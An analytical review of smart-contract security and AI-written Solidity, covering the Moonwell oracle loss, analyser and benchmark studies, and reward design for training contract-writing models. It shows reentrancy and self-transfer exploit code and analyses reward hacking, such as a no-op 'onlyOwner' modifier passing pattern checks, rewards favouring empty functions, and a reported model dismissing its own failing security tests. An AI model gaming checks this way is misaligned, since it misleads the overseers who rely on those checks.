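Errors that depend on what a number means are common in this field. *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, examined 516 real vulnerabilities from 2021 and 2022 to see which ones existing tools could detect. *GPTScan* (2024) reports that the tools could not detect about 80% of such flaws because nobody had described the relevant property in a form they could check. Invariant fuzzing has the same limitation, since a fuzzer can't find a wrong price unless someone has specified what a correct price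 is.

### Comparing the price with the market

A price-sanity test is the simplest check that would have caught the error. Before the vote, a developer copies the live blockchain locally, applies the proposal to the copy and compares the new cbETH price with a reference. The reference could have been the price from the oracle that Moonwell's existing cbETH market was already using, or the price on any large exchange.

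The tolerance hardly matters for an error this big. A test that required agreement within 10% would have rejected $1.12, and so would one that only required a price above $100. These tests would miss a formula that was wrong by 3%, though, and they can't catch a feed that goes wrong after launch.

A lending service can keep checking prices while it runs. *2026 Week 18 VIPs* (2026), a set of governance proposals at the rival lending service Venus, would compare the reported price of each monitored token with its price in an exchange pool, using a threshold of 10%. But an attacker can sometimes move a pool's price with a flash loan, a large loan taken out and repaid within one transaction, and could perhaps trigger a false alarm that way.

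Anthias Labs' four-minute response shows that the error was easy to detect from live data. The same comparison, made a few days earlier on a copy of the blockchain, would have caught the error before anyone lost money.

### Checking the units

The other promising check needs no market data. It requires both sides of an equation to have the same units, as in physics. The first number is in ETH per cbETH and the second is in USD per ETH. Their product is in USD per cbETH, the unit the lending contracts use. The first number alone has the wrong unit, whatever its value.

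The language F# lets programmers attach units to numbers, and its compiler rejects equations whose units don't match. Solidity has no such feature, as the security firm Trail of Bits explains in *Spotting issues in DeFi with dimensional analysis* (2026). Some projects write the units in comments instead. Reserve Protocol, for example, labels a price `D27{UoA/tok}`, meaning units of account per token, stored with 27 decimal places. Comments help human readers, but the compiler ignores them. Trail of Bits describes a unit mismatch in CAP Labs' code, which passed a token's number of decimal places to a function that expected an amount of tokens. Both are whole numbers, so the code compiled.

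A program can do this checking. ScType, which Brian Zhang presented in *Towards Finding Accounting Errors in Smart Contracts* (2024), builds on Slither's internal representation of a contract. It gives some variables financial types, works out the types of the others and reports conflicts. Zhang tested it on 57 known accounting bugs from 29 projects. Of these, 33 (58%) were type errors, and ScType caught 29 of those (87.9%). It also found six new bugs in a project that was in an auditing contest at the time.

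ScType needs some correct types to start from, and people have to fill these in by hand, according to *NumScout* (2025), which describes another tool for numerical flaws. In March 2026, Trail of Bits released a plug-in for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that has a language model label the numbers with their units and then looks for labels that conflict. *Try our new dimensional analysis Claude plugin* (2026) reports that it found, on average, 93% of a set of unit errors from the firm's unpublished audits, compared with 50% for a basic prompt. These figures don't show how many false alarms it raised, and Trail of Bits does not expect it to find every error.

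Neither tool has a published result on Moonwell's code. Both would have had a good chance of catching the error if the new price oracle had been labeled "USD per cbETH" and the feed behind it "ETH per cbETH". If the only mistake was a wrong address in a settings file, somebody would have had to record the unit of the feed at that address, and a person careful enough to do that might well have noticed the error without either tool.

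### The dispute over the model's part

Public discussion soon turned to Claude. Pashov, a security auditor, pointed to the co-author line and publicly wondered about "vibe-coding", letting a model write code with little human scrutiny. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that he later softened his criticism, saying that even a senior developer could have made the mistake, but still faulted the project for testing too little.

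Ohtamaa argued that it did not matter who wrote the code, because integration tests, which run several parts of a system together, catch such errors either way. In this case, he said, "there was no test case for price sanity". He also said that a person should have checked the deployment by hand. He gave the pull request to Claude and asked which price oracle's address was incorrect and why. Because he had already said that an address was wrong, even a perfect answer would not show that Claude would have raised the problem in an ordinary review.

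Moonwell's history supports Ohtamaa's explanation, because the service was evidently weak at checking prices before Claude's name appeared on this change. Bad prices had already cost it about $1.7 million in October 2025 and $3.7 million in November. In November, a price oracle valued one token, a form of staked ether, at more than 1.6 million ether. A crude upper limit would have rejected that price. Protos and Behnke (2025), in *Explained*, trace both losses to faulty price data and don't mention code written by a model.

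Some accounts nevertheless state the model's role as a fact. The machine-written summary in OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes the loss to faulty code that Claude co-authored. The evidence for this is weak. Xia and colleagues note that Claude Code adds the co-author line by default, so it shows little more than that the developer used the tool. Moonwell's post-mortem does not attribute the loss to AI-generated code.

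Rekt's list of Claude's contributions suggests that Claude wasn't the source of the wrong price. The list consists of the stricter test, a fix to number validation, a way to avoid deploying the same price oracle twice, and the removal of an unused import. None of these selects the price feed for cbETH. If the list is complete, Claude improved a test of the price but left out the comparison that would have caught the error, as did everyone else who worked on the change. But a list of edits can't show who first suggested the configuration or what the developer asked for. Only a record of the developer's session with Claude could show that, and neither Moonwell nor the developer appears to have released one.

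## What analysers find in contracts written by models

A pattern-based analyser had almost nothing to flag in Moonwell's price error. Reentrancy, by contrast, has a recognisable pattern and is among the most common findings in contracts written by models.

The `withdraw` function shown earlier pays the caller before setting the caller's record to zero. Here is an ordinary functional test for it, in the style of the testing tool Foundry. The test assumes that the contract also has a `deposit` function and lets anyone read `balance`.

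```solidity
function testWithdraw() public {
    vm.deal(alice, 1 ether);       // give Alice 1 ether
    vm.startPrank(alice);          // make the next calls as Alice
    bank.deposit{value: 1 ether}();
    bank.withdraw();
    assertEq(alice.balance, 1 ether);
    assertEq(bank.balance(alice), 0);
}
```

Both checks at the end pass. Alice has an ordinary account, so no code runs when her ether arrives. An attacker would use a contract instead, with a function that runs on every incoming payment:

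```solidity
receive() external payable {
    if (address(bank).balance >= 1 ether) bank.withdraw();
}
```

Suppose the attacker has deposited 1 ether and other users have deposited 2.

| Step | Attacker's record | Ether left in the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker calls `withdraw` | 1 | 3 |
| First payment arrives, `receive` calls `withdraw` again | 1 | 2 |
| Second payment arrives, `receive` calls again | 1 | 1 |
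| Third payment arrives, `receive` stops | 1 | 0 |
| All three calls finish, each setting the record to zero | 0 | 0 |

The attacker's record ends at zero, as it should, so the last line of Alice's test would pass even after the theft. The repair moves one statement up:

```solidity
function withdraw() public {
    uint owed = balance[msg.sender];
    balance[msg.sender] = 0;
    (bool sent, ) = msg.sender.call{value: owed}("");
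    require(sent);
}
```

A nested call now reads a record of zero and gets nothing. If the payment fails, `require` undoes all the function's changes, which restores the record, so an honest user loses nothing. Both versions pass Alice's test, but Slither flags only the order of statements in the first.

### How often the analysers raise an alarm

In February 2026, Do and colleagues published a scan of 1,033 contracts written by three models. They started from 52 existing contracts, had GPT-4.1 summarise what each one did, and used GPT-5-mini to reword the summaries as requests from a junior developer. This produced 34 prompts, which they ran about ten times on each model through GitHub Copilot. They counted a contract as vulnerable if Slither reported at least one problem of low, medium or high severity.

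| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable contracts | 47.4% | 53.2% | over 75% |
| Reentrancy findings | 48 | 71 | 138 |
| Access control findings | 10 | 16 | 70 |
| Missing input validation | 22 | 21 | 8 |
| Denial of service | 18 | 17 | 10 |
| All findings | 232 | 294 | 564 |
| High-severity findings | 24 | 41 | 16 |
| Average length in lines | 33 | 59 | 222 |
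| Findings per 1,000 lines | 19.8 | 13.8 | 8.1 |

The last row is calculated from the study's totals. Sonnet 4.5 looks worst by the share of vulnerable contracts and best by high-severity findings or findings per line. Its contracts were nearly seven times as long as GPT-4.1's. A longer contract gives Slither more code to flag but may also do more for its user, so neither measure is obviously fairer.

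The prompts are a bigger problem, because the researchers deliberately started from vulnerable contracts and some of the flaws carried over into the prompts. One prompt asks for a contract that pays refunds to a list of people and cancels the whole transaction if any payment fails. That design is a denial-of-service flaw, since one recipient who refuses the money blocks everyone's refund. A model that follows the prompt is still counted as having produced a flaw, so these rates may be higher than ordinary requests would produce.

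Vella, Cinà and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Assessment of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts in Ethereum*, ran Slither and Mythril on contracts that GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Coder wrote from prompts in a public dataset. Mythril applies symbolic execution to the compiled contract, and they limited it to 20 minutes per contract. The paper gives the number of contracts as 250, though its percentages imply 250 from each model.

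At first, 139 of GPT-4's contracts (55%) and 46 of DeepSeek-Coder's (18%) did not compile. Small repairs by hand reduced these rates to 36% and 16%. Among the contracts that then compiled, Slither found a vulnerability in about 44% of GPT-4's and 69% of DeepSeek-Coder's. Mythril reported 64 problems in GPT-4's contracts, including 34 cases of reentrancy, and 130 in DeepSeek-Coder's, including 83 cases of reentrancy. Unguarded withdrawals were much rarer, with 5 in GPT-4's contracts and 6 in DeepSeek-Coder's.

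*Code Generation of Smart Contracts with LLMs*, which Olivieri, Beste and colleagues presented at the software reliability conference ISSRE in 2025, examined contracts for Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain system that companies use for private ledgers. Developers usually write Fabric contracts in the language Go. Six models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and several small open ones, wrote 8,063 contracts. After discarding duplicates and files with broken syntax, the researchers ran two static analysers on the remaining 7,550, and a security expert checked the warnings by hand. About 29% of the contracts had at least one real flaw. The main flaws were ignoring errors, computing sums that could overflow, and reading the local clock, which may differ between the network's computers. Several of these flaws are specific to Fabric or Go, so the 29% isn't directly comparable with the Solidity figures.

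One DeepSeek-Coder contract in that study contains a mistake that a simple test would probably miss. Its token transfer subtracts from the sender's balance and adds to the recipient's, but Fabric reads balances as they stood before the transaction began. Someone with 10 tokens who sends 5 to themselves therefore ends up with 15. (The code also has a type error that Go's compiler would reject. The study required only valid syntax.)

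### Five hundred real functions

Unlike these studies, *Beyond Code Similarity* (Salzano, Scalabrino and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the generated code worked as intended, using 500 functions from contracts already running on the blockchain. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, CodeLlama (13 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-Coder-v2 (16 billion) each wrote every function twice, once from only its notice, a short description that developers write for users, and once with up to five similar functions added as examples. All four models were already dated when the benchmark appeared in November 2025.

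A Solidity function can't run by itself, so the researchers had another model build a small contract around each one. Only 198 of the 500 originals compiled this way, and fewer of the generated versions did. The researchers then ran each original and its generated version on the same inputs, including random values and extremes such as zero. They counted a call as correct if both versions returned the same result or both rejected the call.

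| Model | Contracts tested | Correct calls | Contracts correct on every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59 | 20.8% | 8.5% |
| with examples | 101 | 29.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11 | 25.6% | 9.1% |
| with examples | 130 | 37.0% | 13.8% |
| CodeLlama | 136 | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| with examples | 137 | 23.6% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-v2 | 140 | 21.7% | 7.9% |
| with examples | 143 | 45.2% | 23.1% |

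Gemini's 9.1% is one contract out of 11. The scores are somewhat harsh, since a different result isn't always a worse one. In one case the original function lets the owner set any price, and GPT-4o added a check that the price is above zero. GPT-4o's version is more careful, but it loses marks because it gives a different result when the price is zero. A short notice also can't convey every rule in the original, so a human programmer working from it would presumably fail some of the same tests.

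The generated code was simpler than the original and cheaper to run. The originals used 34,637 gas per call on average, while the versions the models wrote without examples averaged between 21,909 (Gemini) and 28,861 (GPT-4o). Cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of separate paths through a function, averaged 3.08 in the originals and between 2.51 and 2.60 in the models' versions.

Salzano and colleagues think the likely reason is that models leave out validation and other non-trivial logic. They give the example of `setMtdAmount`, which stores an amount that the contract uses for its prices. The original requires the new amount to be above zero and different from the old one, then saves it and updates the prices. GPT-4o's version left out the second check and the price update. The missing update may be more serious, because the contract would keep using the old prices.

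The evidence that this happens generally is weaker than the examples suggest. When the researchers counted `require` statements, the usual form of a check in Solidity, they found no significant difference between original and generated functions in six of the eight combinations of model and prompt, and only a small difference in the other two. They may also have discarded some checks, because models often split their answer into an outer function with the checks and an inner one with the main logic, and the researchers kept only the one with more statements.

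The gas comparison has a similar weakness. It compares only the generated functions that compiled, which were probably simpler than average, with the average for all the originals. GPT-4o's functions that matched the original on at least 75% of inputs averaged 32,703 gas, only about 6% below the average for the originals. These models clearly dropped important checks in some functions, but the study doesn't show that they generally did so.

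### Rewarding cheap or short code

Training a model to use less gas could nevertheless turn an occasional missing check into a habit, because every check uses gas. Low gas use is a sensible goal, and Peng and colleagues included it in their preference pairs.

Suppose a developer trains a model with GRPO, giving 1 point for passing the tests and a bonus of 0.01 for low gas use. The model writes eight versions of a function, and all of them pass. Four include an owner check, and only the other four earn the bonus. The rewards are therefore 1.00 and 1.01, with a mean of 1.005 and a standard deviation of 0.005. Each version with the check gets an advantage of −1, and each version without it gets +1.

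GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so when the rewards in a group differ only by a bonus, a bonus of 0.01 has the same effect on training as a bonus of 1. A bonus for brevity would work the same way. This case is hypothetical, and it would not arise if another part of the reward penalised the missing check heavily enough.

In *SolEval* (2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote contracts that used less gas than GPT-4o's, but it passed fewer tests and had a worse vulnerability rate. DeepSeek-V3 passed the most tests and wrote the least gas-efficient contracts of the larger models. These two comparisons suggest, but don't establish, that low gas use is a poor proxy for quality.

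### How far to trust the counts

Neither Solidity scan reports how many of Slither's or Mythril's alarms were real. The one example that Vella and colleagues discuss in detail seems to be partly a false alarm. In a game written by DeepSeek-Coder, players buy characters called miners at prices stored in a table, which Slither flagged as never being filled. The researchers conclude that an attacker could get a miner for nothing, since a missing price reads as zero. But the function they print requires the price to be above zero, so the purchase would fail. If the table really is empty, the contract still has a serious bug, because nobody can buy anything.

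The results also depend heavily on which severity levels count. In the same study, more than 80% of Slither's findings were informational notes or suggestions for saving gas. Flagged contracts had about seven findings each with these included and about one without them. Do and colleagues' data already exclude such notes, but 868 of the 1,090 findings were low severity. If they had counted only high-severity findings, at most about 5% of Sonnet 4.5's contracts would have been classed as vulnerable, instead of over 75%. The maximum would be about 7% for GPT-4.1 and about 11% for Gemini 2.5, so Sonnet 4.5 could go from the worst of the three to the best.

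The reentrancy findings show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Sonnet 4.5's contracts had 138 reentrancy findings but only 16 high-severity findings of any kind, so at least 122 of the 138 were less severe than the `withdraw` flaw. Slither's mildest reentrancy warning means only that entries in the contract's log could appear in the wrong order.

Expert labels can be wrong too. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed EVMbench, a benchmark that OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm built from real audits, and found at least four flaws labelled high severity that nobody could exploit in practice.

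Analysers also miss flaws, so the counts are too low. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a case from general-purpose code in which the static analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of a set of programs written by GitHub Copilot, while people who read the programs found it in 73.84%.

Olivieri and colleagues have the best figures on the accuracy of contract analysers, although they didn't test Solidity tools. Revive^CC, which matches patterns in the text, found 687 real flaws, and about 19% of its warnings were false. GoLiSA, which works out what values a program's variables can hold, found 4,012 real flaws, and about 10% of its warnings were false. Much of the difference in flaws found is because Revive^CC has no rules for some of the most common ones. An expert checked only the warnings, so flaws that both tools missed were not counted.

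The analysers' largest gap is in business logic. Do and colleagues acknowledge that Slither relies on the signatures of vulnerable code and can't detect complex or market-based flaws. The logic error category in their table contains only errors that match one of Slither's patterns.

None of the three scans included contracts that people wrote to the same specifications and that the researchers scanned with the same tools, so a vulnerability rate of 50% could be better or worse than the human rate. *SmartEval* (2026) has suitable material for this comparison, with 9,000 contracts by models and 9,000 by experts. It attributes differences between the two sets to the models reading the specification literally, while the experts used their own judgement about design and running costs. That would be consistent with the missing checks, since specifications often don't mention them.

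### What AI reviewers add

A language model can in principle catch flaws that no detector describes, because it can work out what a contract is for. *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu, 2026) tested how well 15 models do this, using 88 pairs of short contracts. Each pair has a flawed version and a nearly identical clean one, and the model should report the flaw only in the flawed version.

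The original files often gave the answer away in the name of a function or contract, so the researchers also made a version with neutral names. They tried instructions to reason step by step, and they tried adding Slither's report to the prompt. These are the results for Grok 4.1 Fast in its reasoning mode, which had the best score on the original files:

| Condition | Flaws found (of 88) | False alarms on clean versions (of 88) |
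|---|---|---|
| Original names | 60 | 21 |
| Neutral names | 38 | 24 |
| Neutral names, step-by-step instructions | 22 | 10 |
| Neutral names, Slither's report | 40 | 24 |
| Neutral names, both | 29 | 12 |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on flawed and clean contracts, fell from 0.72 to just under 0.58 without the telltale names. Guessing would score 0.5. No other model did better on the neutral files. Step-by-step instructions led Grok to raise fewer false alarms but also find fewer flaws.

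Giving the models Slither's report raised their balanced accuracy by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. Much of this gain seems to come from copying Slither's findings, which adds little to running Slither alone. With the report in its prompt, one version of Qwen3 30B produced 354% more findings that matched Slither's. Under the step-by-step instructions, the models were supposed to try to disprove Slither's findings, but many wrote plausible justifications for them instead. Unusually, the same Qwen model raised no false alarms on the 88 clean contracts when given both the report and the step-by-step instructions, but it found only 17 of the 88 flaws.

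The test has limits. Some of its "flaws" are harmless, such as dead code. An automatic classifier graded the answers and was right 92% of the time. Susan and colleagues also set a price cap that excluded expensive models such as Claude Opus 4.5.

Stronger models working as agents have done better on harder material. EVMbench contains 120 flaws from 40 professional audits. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score in February 2026, at 45.6%. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws and repaired 41.5%. In the exploitation test, the agent has to carry out the attack on a local blockchain. A successful attack is much better evidence than a warning because it shows that the flaw can be exploited.

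Agents can also find flaws that nobody had reported. In a project described by Anthropic, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 examined 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known vulnerabilities. In simulation, both agents found two new flaws and wrote attacks worth $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, so it roughly broke even. The scans have no human baseline, since some of the contracts' developers may have used models too.

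### Newer models

All the Solidity in these scans came from models more than a year older than the best ones of late 2026. Research on writing Solidity uses even older models. *Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark in June and tested it on Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama. Nobody seems to have published a vulnerability count for Solidity written by the current leading models. Their contracts probably compile far more often and contain fewer textbook mistakes, but it is harder to guess whether they include the checks that nobody asked for.

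The closest evidence comes from general software. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (October 2026), security experts reviewed 20 failed attempts by each of six recent models. Kimi K3 tended to build everything in the specification but leave out defences that the specification didn't mention. When its own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes dismissed the test as too strict. Claude Fable 5 often reproduced existing code from memory, along with the vulnerability in it. GLM-5.3 sometimes wrote security checks but never called them, so counting the checks would make the code look safer than it was. Because the experts reviewed only failures, their findings don't show how often the models fail.

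## Analysers, symbolic execution and fuzzing as rewards for writing contracts

A tool that flags flaws in finished contracts can also score contracts during training. The most developed attempt at this for Solidity seems to be SmartCoder-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model that Yu, Zhang and colleagues built from the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in September 2025 (*Towards Secure and Explainable Smart Contract Generation*).

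### How SmartCoder-R1 learned

The training had three stages. In the first, the model learned to predict the next piece of text in 186,397 Ethereum contracts and 100,000 samples of other code and prose. In the second, it learned to imitate 7,998 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, each with reasoning about security followed by a function. Security experts corrected or discarded examples that did not compile, contained known flaws or had incomplete reasoning.

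The third stage was GRPO, with 1,200 tasks for training and 491 held back. The model wrote eight answers to each task, and a program scored every answer:

```
R = 0.3 * compile + 0.5 * security + 0.2 * format
```

Each term is 0 or 1. An answer scores 1 on the compile term if the Solidity compiler accepts it, and 1 on the format term if it has at least three steps of reasoning followed by a separate block of code. It scores 1 on the security term if text searches and static analysis scripts find no known flaw pattern, such as a payment made before the contract updates its records or a sensitive function without an owner check. The researchers designed these checks to risk false alarms rather than miss flaws.

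The formula has no term for whether the code does what the user asked. Yu and colleagues measured that separately by running unit tests on functions the finished model wrote.

| Answer | Compile | Security | Format | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, but ignores the request | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Clean, but does not compile | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Does the job, with one finding | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

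The paper says that only code that compiles, has no detectable flaw and comes with clear reasoning gets a high score. But the formula is a plain sum, without a gate that withholds the security points from code that fails to compile. (The 0.7 assumes that the security check can pass such code. A text search can, while an analyser such as Slither normally needs code that compiles, and the paper does not explain how it handled this.)

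Suppose four of the eight answers work but set off an alarm. The other four set off no alarm, but two of them do nothing and two do not compile. The mean reward is 0.675 and the standard deviation is about 0.205. The table compares this with a gated version of the reward, which is zero unless the code compiles and passes functional tests.

| Answers | R | Advantage | Gated R | Gated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
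| 4 that work, with a finding | 0.5 | −0.86 | 0.5 | +1 |
| 2 clean, do nothing | 1.0 | +1.59 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 clean, do not compile | 0.7 | +0.12 | 0 | −1 |

Under the published formula, this group would push the model towards empty functions and, slightly, towards code that doesn't compile. The gate fixes that, but if the four alarms were real, training would now encourage flawed code, because none of the eight answers was both working and safe.

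*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) rewards code for both correctness and security by adding a score for running correctly to one from the analyser Bandit. It addresses general programming problems rather than smart contracts. Bandit flagged nothing in the small evaluation, so the experiment provides little evidence about the security score.

### What the training achieved

Yu and colleagues tested SmartCoder-R1 on 756 functions from 289 deployed contracts. They also trained versions that skipped one or two of the stages.

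| Model | Compiled | Flawed, among those that compiled | Passed all its tests | Passed with no flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartCoder-R1 | 87.7% | 8.6% | 53.8% | 50.5% |
| without reinforcement learning | 84.3% | 18.7% | 32.7% | 24.2% |
| without worked examples | 67.9% | 27.1% | 47.0% | 32.7% |
| without the first stage | 85.1% | 14.2% | 37.2% | 31.8% |
| reinforcement learning only | 24.6% | 9.7% | 15.1% | 14.6% |
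| GPT-4.1 | 84.1% | 30.8% | 52.9% | 30.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.4% | 32.3% | 50.7% | 34.7% |

GPT-4.1 passed the tests almost as often as SmartCoder-R1, so the large gap in the last column comes almost entirely from the security measure. That measure was Slither's output, adjusted after experts reviewed 100 snippets. Training had rewarded SmartCoder-R1, but not GPT-4.1, for passing similar checks. The comparison therefore shows that SmartCoder-R1 learned to avoid patterns that analysers recognise, but whether it also avoids other flaws is unknown.

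The model evidently did not learn the shortcut of writing empty functions. Reinforcement learning raised the share of functions that passed their tests by 21 percentage points, although the reward did not include passing tests. Training used a very low learning rate and a penalty for drifting from the second-stage model, which may have kept the model from finding the shortcut. The rise is harder to explain, because the share of functions that compiled went up by only 3.4 points and the paper offers no other cause.

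The model trained with reinforcement learning alone wrote code that seldom compiled and seldom contained a detected flaw. The reward of 0.7 for clean code that fails to compile might explain this, but the original model may already have been that weak at Solidity.

The choice of weights also raises doubts about the headline figure. With the published weights, 8.6% of the compiled functions were flawed, compared with 18.7% without reinforcement learning. The researchers tried six other settings, which gave between 13.9% and 19.1%. Changing the security weight from 0.5 to either 0.4 or 0.6 made the result worse. The comparison evidently used the same 756 test functions as the main results, and the paper mentions no repeated runs, so some of the published weights' advantage could be luck.

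Reentrancy, which the reward explicitly targeted, was still the most common flaw in the model's output, accounting for 48 of 147 issues. According to the paper's breakdown, these issues came from 83 functions, but a rate of 8.6% implies about 57.

Experts rated the security reasoning good or excellent in 128 of 150 samples, but one of the paper's showcase examples is unconvincing. SmartCoder-R1 wrote a function that gives up ownership of a contract, and the researchers praise it for guarding against reentrancy by logging the event before changing the owner. Writing to the log doesn't run any other contract's code, so the order doesn't affect reentrancy.

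The paper's reward would probably miss the flaw in another of its examples, a withdrawal function written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The function pays a developer's fee and then tries to send the recipient the original balance, without subtracting the fee. If the contract holds 10 ether and the fee is 1, it pays 1 and then tries to send 10 when only 9 remain. The second payment fails and the network reverses both, so nobody can withdraw anything while a fee is due. None of the patterns listed in the paper covers this mistake, but one ordinary test would reveal it.

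### An invariant for a small vault

Some flaws escape both the patterns and the ordinary tests. This vault holds its users' ether and lets them transfer credit to each other:

```solidity
contract Vault {
    mapping(address => uint) public credit;

    function deposit() external payable {
        credit[msg.sender] += msg.value;
    }
    function move(address to, uint amount) external {
        uint mine = credit[msg.sender];
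        uint theirs = credit[to];
        credit[msg.sender] = mine - amount;
        credit[to] = theirs + amount;
    }
    function withdraw(uint amount) external {
        credit[msg.sender] -= amount;
        (bool sent, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
        require(sent);
    }
}
```

`withdraw` correctly updates the record before it pays. Solidity rejects a subtraction that would go below zero, so nobody can move or withdraw more than their credit. A test in which Alice moves credit to Bob passes. But `move` has the same mistake as the Fabric contract described earlier. It reads both balances before it changes either, so a user who moves credit to their own address keeps the original credit and gains the same amount again.

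Dimitrov, Permenev and colleagues (2026), in *Formal verification of smart contracts made easy*, a workshop for developers, give a suitable invariant: the sum of the deposits never exceeds the contract's balance. In Foundry it could look like this:

```solidity
function invariant_solvent() public view {
    uint owed = 0;
    for (uint i = 0; i < users.length; i++) {
        owed += vault.credit(users[i]);
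    }
    assertLe(owed, address(vault).balance);
}
```

Solidity can't list everyone who has an entry in a mapping, so the tester keeps a list of users and lets the fuzzer make calls only from those accounts. The last line requires "at most" rather than "equal to" because outsiders can force extra ether into a contract, which would make a test for equality fail on a sound vault.

| Call | Alice's credit | Bob's credit | Owed | Held |
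|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob deposits 1 ether | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice deposits 1 ether | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Alice moves 1 ether to herself | 2 | 1 | **3** | **2** |
| Alice withdraws 2 ether | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third call breaks the invariant, before any money has left. In the fourth, Alice takes Bob's ether.

### Three checks on the same vault

A static analyser would finish in seconds and probably report nothing, since `move` sends no payment and each of its lines is ordinary. This vault would score 1.0 under SmartCoder-R1's formula if the format was right. Static analysers also raise false alarms, as the Fabric study showed.

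A model can satisfy pattern checks without writing safe code. Suppose the check requires sensitive functions to carry the label `onlyOwner`. A model that writes whole contracts could define the label like this:

```solidity
modifier onlyOwner() { _; }
```

The underscore stands for the body of the function, so this label does nothing. A text search would still find the label on every function that needs it. An analyser that inspects the definition would catch this trick, but any check that relies on the form of the code can have the same kind of gap.

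Symbolic execution treats Alice's address, the recipient and the amount as unknowns. Given the invariant, the tool would have to consider the case where sender and recipient are the same, and the solver would return an amount that breaks it. A developer can replay the result, which removes most doubt about whether the flaw is real. The tool can still raise a false alarm if it assumes a starting state that the real contract could never reach.

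A contract can have too many paths for a tool to check in the time available. Each independent yes-or-no condition can double the number of paths, so 20 conditions allow 1,048,576. Sequences of transactions multiply the number again. A contract with 50 paths per call has 125,000 over three calls, so a tool can run out of time before it reaches a flaw.

A developer who uses such a tool as a reward has to decide how to score a timeout. If timeouts count as safe, the model may learn to write loops and calculations that the tool can't finish analysing, but if they count as unsafe, training will discourage contracts that are complicated for good reasons. Without a stated invariant, the tool can look only for general problems, such as a stranger withdrawing ether or a failed `assert` statement, and a model can avoid failed assertions by never writing an `assert`.

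An invariant fuzzer would find the flaw quickly if the tester set it up well. If recipients are chosen at random from three users, a third of the calls to `move` have the same sender and recipient. But Ethereum has 2¹⁶⁰ possible addresses, and a fuzzer that chose recipients from all of them would almost never pick the sender's. (Real fuzzers improve the odds by reusing addresses that have already come up.) The tester also needs to keep the amounts small, or the vault will reject nearly every call. To find reentrancy, the tester needs to make at least one of the users a contract that calls back when it receives money.

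The fuzzer reports only real violations of the invariant, but a vault that rejects every deposit would still get full marks. So could a vault that allows theft. Suppose `move` took a third argument, naming the user whose credit to move, and didn't check the caller. Anyone could then take Bob's credit, but the total owed would stay the same, so the invariant would still hold. Catching this requires a second invariant, for instance that a user's credit falls only during a call that user made.

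### The cost of checking every sample

SmartCoder-R1's third stage made five passes through 1,200 tasks, with eight answers per task in each pass, or 48,000 answers to score. The times per answer below are assumptions, except for the 20 minutes, which is the limit Vella and colleagues gave Mythril.

| Check | Time per answer | Total processor time | With 100 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 5 seconds | 67 hours | 40 minutes |
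| Invariant fuzzing | 5 minutes | 4,000 hours | 40 hours |
| Symbolic execution | up to 20 minutes | up to 16,000 hours | up to 160 hours |

A company can afford all three, and a developer could save time by running the slow checks only on answers that compile and pass their tests. Writing the invariants probably costs more, because each of 1,200 different tasks would need its own set. A language model could draft them, but it would then be helping to define its own reward, and weak invariants are easier to satisfy.

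As of 2026, no published training run appears to use the results of a fuzzer or a prover to reward a contract-writing model. Researchers have instead used reinforcement learning to train fuzzers. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes RLF, which trains a fuzzer to choose sequences of transactions and rewards it for the flaws it finds and the code it covers. A better fuzzer could provide a better reward for a contract-writing model. FALCON, the Python system described earlier, remains the closest example of training on attacks that a program has run.

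### Feedback while the model is writing

Developers can use the same tools without training the model, by giving it the tools' results and asking it to revise the code. In *SolAgent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes a Solidity file, and a second edits it using Slither's findings and test results from Forge, Foundry's test runner. The cycle runs for up to 50 rounds, but stops early if everything passes, if the pass rate stalls for two rounds, or if the feedback barely changes.

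The benchmark has 81 files and 1,188 tests. Tests for a file that does not compile count as failed.

| Model | Files that compiled, alone → with SolAgent | Tests passed, alone → with SolAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.5% → 95.1% | 25.6% → 64.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 32.1% → 90.1% | 14.1% → 56.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.7% → 91.4% | 18.3% → 54.7% |

Much of the gain came from getting more files to compile. Among Sonnet 4.5's files that compiled, the average pass rate was 77.4% without SolAgent and 78.0% with it. The additional files that compiled with SolAgent were probably harder, so keeping the average steady is still an achievement. The same tests appear to have guided the revisions and produced the final scores, which would give SolAgent an advantage over a model that saw no test results.

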